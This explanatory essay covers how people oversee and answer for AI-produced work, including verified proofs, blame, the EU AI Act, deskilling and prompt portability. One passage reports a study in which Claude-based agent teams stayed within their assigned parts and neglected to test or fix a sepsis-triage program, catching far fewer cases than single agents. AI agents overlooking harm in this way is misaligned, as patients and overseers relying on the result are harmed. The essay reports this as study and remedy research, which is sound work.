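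The difference from human review is clearest in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a computer-checked proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously. Nobody needs to read the proof's 13 million lines, but someone does need to read the statement at the end to make sure that Claude proved Fermat's theorem and not something easier. This is quick here because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

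Software is harder, because no single theorem expresses everything people want from a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such proofs used to require years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most projects. Claude wrote these in a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem.

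OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes work that started from fuzz tests, in which a small program feeds a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Software automatically turned each test into a statement to prove, that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. Claude then wrote the proof, which a proof checker called Rocq could verify.

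The proofs total about 180 million lines. At one line a second, a person would need 50,000 hours to read them, or about 25 working years. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a widely used library.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the 123 libraries. They show only that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test, in a mathematical model of one type of computer. The same guarantee could hold for a program that doesn't do its job, such as an image library that turned every photograph into a blank square.

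A stronger statement can rule this out if someone has already written down what the software should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, matches the published standard for its format. The people who wrote that standard had done the framing long before. Most software has no such document, so someone has to write the statement and judge whether it is right.

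Even when a computer checks the proofs, human checking can be the hardest part of the work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to write computer-checked proofs of results from a research paper. People had to check by hand that the definitions and theorem statements matched the paper's meaning, and this took more human effort than anything else. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, so the team spent most of its time revising them until a human auditor could follow them. A person doing this needs what any checker needs, above all the competence to notice when a definition differs slightly in meaning from the paper's.

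Proofs also cover only the code they are about. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by the software verification company Cryspen, describes a decade of projects in which the large verified parts stayed free of bugs but the code connecting them to other software did not. Developers and users often found those bugs through ordinary review and testing. Someone who hears that a program is "verified" may stop checking the rest of it, which would be a new form of automation bias.

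Little office work allows a formal proof, but the same division is possible on a smaller scale. The manager could have ordinary software confirm that every total in her report follows from the figures above it. She would no longer have to check sums, but the draft with the tax mistake would still pass because its arithmetic is correct. She could add a rule that revenue must exclude tax, but she would only think of it if she already knew about the problem. The comparison with the German shops' accounts doesn't require that knowledge, and software could repeat it for every draft.

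## Who answers for the result, and how do they stay able to judge it?

A person or firm almost always answers for work that AI has done, because an AI has no money, job or licence to lose. This is fair only if whoever answers for a mistake could have prevented it. Preventing mistakes takes control over the work and enough skill to judge it, and handing work to AI can weaken both.

### Doing, controlling and answering

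Controlling a task means being able to change or stop it. An AI may do the work while one person controls it and another answers for the result. With the market report, an agent may write the pages while the sales director sets the deadline and the manager signs the report. If the report leaves out Polish value added tax and the company loses money, the board will question the manager, although she did little of the work and controlled only part of it.

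In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. A contract can move such a cost to a software supplier or an insurer, but a firm still pays it.

### The moral crumple zone

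Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, yet the pilots remain legally responsible for it. American regulations specify this directly and courts have consistently upheld it, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). The rule can leave a pilot blamed for something she could barely influence.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a whole system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

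One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the main tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted.

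Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later found problems throughout the plant's organisation, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room, the regulators, and the managers who had cut corners on valve tests and kept the reactor running with a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

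Her evidence is a close reading of accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how people with little control can be blamed, but not how often they are. Some operators do deserve blame. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same time, information and authority would have prevented the mistake. A manager who has seven seconds to check each of an agent's 1,000 actions is not at fault for missing most problems, but she is at fault if she has fifteen minutes to read an offer to a Polish distributor and doesn't open it.

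Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn of the opposite problem: generative AI creates a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when others bear the consequences. Their paper summarises three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. An employee can submit an impressive AI-written analysis that contains errors or hides how little she understands. Murray, in *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, an account of the same research, explains that colleagues who act on the analysis may never trace the mistake back to her.

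Armstrong and Shah would therefore hold workers accountable for what they produce with AI, to give them a reason to learn the material. They also suggest planting random errors and rewarding people for vigilance. Their advice comes from case studies, and they did not test it against an alternative. It is compatible with Elish's argument as long as the worker has the means to check, since penalties can make a careless reviewer check more carefully but can't give her information that the system doesn't display.

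### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Software that ranked applicants for jobs in the company's new Polish shops would normally count as high-risk, while AI used for the market report normally would not.

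Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

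When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give those people the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

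These rules offer some protection against the moral crumple zone. A company that puts an untrained clerk in charge of ranking software breaks its own duty, whatever the clerk approves. But neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires a test of whether overseers catch mistakes. A company could train its staff well and then give each of them 600 applicants a day to review. The Act also leaves it mostly to other laws to determine who compensates people harmed by a system.

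The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Who signs a proof?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have had to decide quickly who answers for work done by AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. It also describes a dispute over credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

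The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are letting authors use AI for the 2027 conference, but an author of each paper must explain it in a video. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names and are limited to five per person. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

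Each practice fits a different idea of responsibility. The third and fourth columns below are an interpretation, because people can decide whose name goes on a paper without stating a theory of responsibility.

| Practice | Who signs | What responsibility amounts to | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | People only | Being a person whom others can question, and who has a reputation to lose | Whether that person understands the AI's part of the work |
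| OpenAI's papers | The company | Being an organisation that can stand behind a result and correct it | Which person can explain the result |
| Anthropic's papers | Claude | Having done the work | Who will deal with an error |
| STOC 2027 | Named people, who may use AI | Being able to explain the work | How much of it the authors did |

When a model finds an algorithm without human input, as Anthropic reports Claude did in its work on 3-SAT, naming a person as the discoverer would be false. But a reader who finds a gap in the paper needs someone to fix it, and in practice that is Anthropic. A paper could credit the model with the discovery and name a person who will answer questions about it.

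STOC's rule is the only one of the four that tests whether the person who signs is competent. The test is imperfect because an author could read out an AI-written script, and viewers of a recording can't interrupt with a question. The bicycle company's board has a better test, because it can ask the manager why the company keeps only €451 per bicycle in Poland, and then ask what would happen if the tax rate rose.

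Even when a proof checker has verified every step, someone must still judge whether earlier researchers deserve credit and whether the result is worth attention.

### When everyone is responsible for a part

Dividing work among several agents can leave nobody checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and their business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Catching 95% of cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

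Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each built one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from how capable the model is or how safely one agent works alone.

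The researchers had another Claude model search the transcripts for signs of diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who may each fail to help in an emergency when others are present. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it once they noticed. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts even when they saw harm that a single agent would have dealt with.

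Across the five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' programs. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the estimated difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

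They also tried several remedies on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. Neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. These remedies worked better:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
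|---|---|
| The project manager writes a safety specification | 15 percentage points |
| One coder becomes safety lead, with power to change any file | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

When all the coders shared responsibility, each also had instructions to fix any safety problem, wherever it came from. The safety lead's advantage therefore seems to come from having sole responsibility as well as the power to act. Combining a lead with a specification was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. On a set of consulting proposals, adding an agent as an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent.

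All the models were from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently. The sepsis score also leaves out the cost of treatment. A program can score higher by treating more patients, because it catches more sepsis, but the extra treatment uses money that a hospital may need elsewhere.

An agent acting as safety lead can control the work but can't answer for it. If the manager uses a team of agents for her report, she could put one in charge of testing the whole report against the German shops' accounts and reporting to her. Someone then has to decide what to do about the problems it finds.

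### Does delegation erode the skill to judge?

A person with clear responsibility and the power to reject a report still has to recognise a bad one. Bainbridge worried that automation removes the practice through which people learn to do this. Many professionals share this worry. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether they are right.

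Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. They were not significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI-written code. The researchers think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

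How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
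| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. But the pattern matches the results for the consultants at Boston Consulting Group, where those who handed over the whole task gained no skills. The first and last rows also show that people can still learn when AI writes the code. Like those in the first row, the two people in the last row had AI write it, but they then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked.

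The programmers were learning a new skill, but in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested abilities that most adults already have. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 1,222 participants to solve problems with or without an assistant running on GPT-5. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

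| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI use / no AI | Skipped: earlier AI use / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could stay in the study by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

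In the second experiment, 61% of people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the lower score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before. But their participants' pay didn't depend on the last three problems, and the researchers tested them immediately. The results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or would appear in someone whose job depends on the answer.

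### Doctors with and without the machine

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI image-recognition system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the system was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date.

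The researchers looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, that fell to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

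The study compared two periods and didn't randomise exposure to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other differences.

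A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
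|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but they showed no sign of lasting learning after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss.

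Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people work without AI again. That would reassure a doctor who gives up the system more than one who uses it every day and has to manage without it when it breaks down. The two studies counted different growths and used different systems, which could also explain the conflict.

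The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years but covered only 13 doctors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence on larger groups is scarce. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. It is still unclear whether delegation makes it harder for people to build skills, but the trials suggest that this depends on which part of the thinking they hand over.

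### Which skills can safely lapse?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery.

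This is one surgeon's recollection, and it covers many complications but not all. Until the new methods could deal with a complication, a hospital still needed someone who could operate the old way. A skill is safe to lose only once its replacement works. Expecting the replacement to work one day isn't enough, because patients need treatment in the meantime.

Three questions help decide which skills to keep. Does the person need the skill to notice when the AI is wrong? Do other skills she needs depend on it? If the AI fails, must someone use the skill before help can arrive? A skill can lapse if the answer to all three is no.

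| Skill | Notice errors? | Basis for other skills? | Needed at once? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the exact syntax of a programming library | Rarely | Hardly | No | Let it lapse |
| Diagnosing errors in a program | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Keep it |
| Fractions, for a pupil | Sometimes | Yes, for algebra | No | Learn it before delegating |
| Flying by hand, for a pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Practise it regularly |
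| Formatting charts, for the manager | No | No | No | Let it lapse |
| Knowing how sales tax affects a margin, for the manager | Yes | Yes | No | Keep it |

Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread, while reading code, diagnosing errors and understanding concepts remain necessary for supervising AI. The reason for the row on fractions comes from Liu and colleagues, who point out that a calculator can do the sums, but a pupil who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra.

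Airlines train pilots in simulators to maintain skills that would otherwise fade through reliance on autopilot. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes how instructors routinely introduce faults, so pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. The manager could do something similar by writing a few reports herself each year. Suppose AI drafts 50 reports a year, one in 20 is bad, and each bad one she misses wastes 72 hours of the company's time. If lack of practice lowers the share she catches from 80% to 60%, the extra misses waste an average of 36 hours a year. Writing two reports a year herself takes about 12 hours more than having AI draft them, so it is worthwhile if it prevents that decline.

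If only one draft in 500 is bad, the same decline wastes less than two hours a year. Practice would then be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than 600 hours. The fall from 80% to 60% is an assumption, but the manager could measure the real change by planting errors in drafts.

A company doesn't need every employee to keep every skill. One person who understands Polish tax may be enough, if she sees every report that depends on it and has the authority to stop any of them. But she will retire one day. Murray reports that the MIT researchers warn that fields with high potential for AI may hire fewer beginners in the short term and later lack experienced people who can interpret and test what AI produces. A company can lose a skill this way even if no current employee forgets anything.

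## What carries over when the model changes?

People learn to work with AI by using one model, and then its developer replaces it. A prompt tuned closely to the old model often loses some of its benefit on the new one and can even do harm. Advice should last longer when it depends on something a new model doesn't change, such as what only the user knows or who bears the consequences of a mistake. Nobody has yet shown whether a person's skill with one model carries over to the next.

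### Old prompts on a new image model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the gain from a better model depends on users writing better prompts for it. In December 2023, 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to reproduce one of 15 pictures by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt without the user's knowledge. Participants did not know which of the three they were using.

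The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and calculated their average similarity to the target, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed the same, so the extra words probably added detail.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. If Q(model, prompts) is the average score of a set of prompts on a model, the total gain is

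Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts),

and it splits into two parts:

- model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)
- prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The prompting effect was 0.0079, or 49%.

| Prompts from users of | Score on DALL-E 2 | Score on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
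| DALL-E 2 | baseline | 0.0084 above baseline |
| DALL-E 3 | no significant difference | 0.0164 above baseline |

Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not help on DALL-E 2 (the lower left cell), so if we changed the prompts first and the model second, we would attribute nearly all of the improvement to the model. The 49% is the share of the improvement that users would have lost by upgrading and keeping their old prompts, not the share that better prompts alone would have produced.

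The prompting effect is also less certain than the model effect. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, so the true share could be much smaller or larger than half. Nobody in the experiment switched models, so the people using DALL-E 3 learned its abilities without having to overcome habits from DALL-E 2.

Automatically rewriting users' prompts with GPT-4 erased 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which harms a prompt meant to copy a specific picture. A rewriting tool might have done better if it had been given the user's goal of making an exact copy.

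This was one upgrade between two image models that are now old. A newer test on a similar task had a different result. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes software that searches for a prompt to reproduce a given picture. Prompts it found using one image model still outperformed a simpler method's prompts on two other image models. DALL-E 2 may have been too weak to use the extra detail.

### Newer tests with language models

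How well a text prompt carries over depends heavily on the prompt and the model it moves to. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used software to search for good prompts for solving chess puzzles on eight models. They then tested the best prompt from each of seven models on the other seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

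A large gain on one model did not reliably predict that a prompt would help other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, up to 7.6 percentage points on average, but its best prompt lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. A prompt tuned on Jev, a much weaker system that only picks from a list of legal moves, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than any of the methods achieved by tuning prompts on DeepSeek itself.

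Lesort and colleagues also tested whether the improved puzzle prompts transferred to another task, by having three models use them to play against a chess engine. The quality of the models' moves did not improve significantly. A prompt that helps a model find a winning move when one exists may therefore not help it play a whole game.

Four other tests give a similarly mixed picture:

- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice drawn from a model's own reasoning raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and advice drawn from other models raised it by 1.3. When the task was to predict a program's errors, borrowed advice kept most of its value. On two of the other three tasks, it lowered the average score slightly.
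- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts (standing instructions) tuned for one model changed the accuracy of others by −1.4% on average.
- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tests prompts designed to make a model's answers more varied. On one small model, prompts found using two other models achieved only 64% to 67% of the gain in variety that its own prompts did.
- In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), software shortened prompts as far as one model would tolerate. The shortened prompt from one mid-sized model failed on all five others. Prompts from the largest model also transferred less well than those from a model an eighth of its size.

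In all of these tests, software tuned or trimmed the prompts, or generated them from one model's output. These methods can exploit quirks that a person would never notice, so the prompts may depend more on one model than an ordinary request does. The brief for the market report, which says that the company sells only through its own shops, was not tuned to any model.

### When a company has to replace its model

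Companies that build software on a language model can't always choose when to change it. Tursio, for example, makes an application that lets people question a company's databases in ordinary language. In *Prompt Migration*, Tursio staff members Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report that they built the application on GPT-4-32k in 2023. When OpenAI retired that model, they moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI soon retired GPT-4.5-preview too, with three months' notice, and they moved to GPT-4.1.

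| Model and prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, old prompts | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview, old prompts | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1, old prompts | 98% |
| GPT-4.1, rewritten prompts | 100% |

Some failures came from instructions missing from the old prompts. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than GPT-4 and infers less. For instance, when a question mentioned "last three months", the model did not sort the results. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which the rest of the software could not process. The rewritten prompts spell out the output format and the rules, and give examples.

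Tursio's team reached both scores of 100% by revising prompts until the model passed every test. They had already done this for GPT-4-32k, so a new model could only match that score or fall short of it. The table therefore shows that changing the model caused a few failures and that people could fix them, but it doesn't show that the newer models were worse at the job overall.

Prompts don't always need rewriting when the model changes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in a working system. The old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on the new model, and neither people nor software produced a clearly better one. Some automatically tuned prompts reduced errors on the first set of questions, mainly because the model declined to answer more often, but accuracy fell on a second set. A company would therefore do well to try its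 old prompts unchanged first and revise only those that fail.

Tripathi and colleagues now keep a set of 110 test questions, drawn from real use and sorted into three levels of difficulty, to run on each new model. Writing them took time and a good understanding of the data. A company can reuse the questions even after discarding every prompt they were meant to test.

### Workflows built around an agent

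Developers call everything around an agent's model the *harness*, including its instructions, tools, memory and the order of its steps. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a test in which software tuned a harness using Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then replaced Opus with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 without changing the harness. Haiku completed 35.6% of the tasks with the tuned harness, compared with 30.0% with the default one.

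Haiku reached only 31.4% and 30.2% with harnesses from two other tuning methods, so the benefit depended on the tuning method. Both models also come from the same company, and the harness moved from a stronger model to a weaker one. That kind of transfer is useful for a firm that develops a workflow on an expensive model and runs it on a cheap one. A firm that upgrades moves in the opposite direction, and its workflow may contain steps that only the older model needed.

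A workflow can also contain lessons that were never true of any model. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had one model repeatedly try to improve the harness of another model that repairs software, and write down lessons about how to make improvements. When the first model could only read records of past failures, none of its later harnesses beat the original in validation. When it could try each change on a real task before submitting it, the repair agent's success rate on new tasks rose from 34% to 41%. Each result comes from a single run. People face the same risk, for example when a manager reads one bad report and decides that the AI "needs shorter instructions" without testing the idea.

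### The same model with a reworded task

A lesson can fail to carry over even when the model stays the same. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, gave models seven economic decision problems, each in 40 wordings. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Calling the first player "Employee 47" instead of "Player A" doesn't change what anyone stands to gain, so it shouldn't change the decision.

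The researchers fitted a simple rule to a model's choices under some of the wordings, using the sums of money involved to predict each choice. They then compared it with a rule fitted directly to a wording left out of the first fit. The difference between the two rules, measured on a scale from 0 (interchangeable) to 1, averaged 0.349 across four models. It was only 0.052 for choices between lotteries, but 0.525 in two games about sharing money and trusting another player.

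Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.326, but raised it by 21% in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning sometimes makes a model focus on the numbers and sometimes on the story around them, such as what would be fair. The models were fairly small or old, and the measure shows whether their choices were predictable, not whether they were good. Still, testing a habit with several wordings of the task helps avoid attributing to the model an effect that depends on one phrase.

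### Users change their habits too

The way people prompt changes over the years. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later users were less polite, and the share who spelled out the action they wanted had fallen by 14.9 percentage points. They seem to have expected the model to infer more of what they wanted. By contrast, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that instructions became longer and more specific over time. The two studies used different sets of conversations, and changes in who was using the models could explain part of either trend.

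*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The variety of their wording differed significantly between their last sessions with GPT-3.5 and their first with GPT-4. According to the paper, a new model may lead people to explore again. This would help them find out what the new model can do, but the comparison of wording doesn't show whether they got better answers.

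### Separating skill with AI from skill alone

If prompts often need revising, the ability to revise them may be what lasts. Riedl and Weidmann tried to measure such an ability. They analysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to 396 questions from ChatBench, the same experiment Kong and colleagues used to study trust and overlap. Each person first answered questions alone (usually three), then answered nine with help from a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

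Someone who scores well with AI may simply be good at physics, or may have had easy questions. The researchers therefore gave each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

- log odds of a correct answer alone = solo ability − difficulty alone
- log odds of a correct answer with AI = collaborative ability − difficulty with AI

Different people answered the same questions, some alone and some with AI, which lets the statistical model estimate each person's solo and collaborative ability and each question's difficulty with and without AI, all at once. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 both alone and with AI. Anna has a solo ability of 0 and a collaborative ability of 1.5, and Ben has 1 and 1.2. Ben is more likely to answer correctly alone (73% to Anna's 50%), but Anna is more likely to answer correctly with AI (82% to Ben's 77%).

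Such reversals happen. The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34 (interval 0.15 to 0.54). It was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, whose solo ability is easier to estimate. A statistical model with separate solo and AI abilities also predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability. People who do well alone therefore tend to do well with AI, but a firm that picks its AI users by their unaided work will overlook some of the people who work best with AI.

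### Gains of 24 and 16 points

People were right more often with AI than alone, by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The researchers call these gains synergy, but they look quite different when measured against the better of the person and the AI. Llama alone was right only 39% of the time, less often than people alone, so all 16 points still count. GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time and people alone 55.5%, so about 15 of the 24 points only bring people up to the model's level. The remaining gain of roughly 8 or 9 points is uncertain, since Kong and colleagues found no such gain in data from the same experiment.

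GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 32 points, but people with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only about six. A better model may therefore help a person who works alongside it much less than benchmark scores suggest. A firm that lets the model answer unaided would get the full difference.

Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment on one-way advice, in which 1,621 people classified texts or solved logic problems. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. Nearly all the gain came from questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In ChatBench, however, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. The ability to converse could explain this difference, but the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

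### Inferring what the AI knows

The researchers suspected that people who work well with AI are better at judging what information it has, just as good members of human teams are better at judging what their colleagues know. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. A user shows it when she writes, for example, "You can't see the diagram, so here are the three lengths". Language models rated people's messages for signs of this ability.

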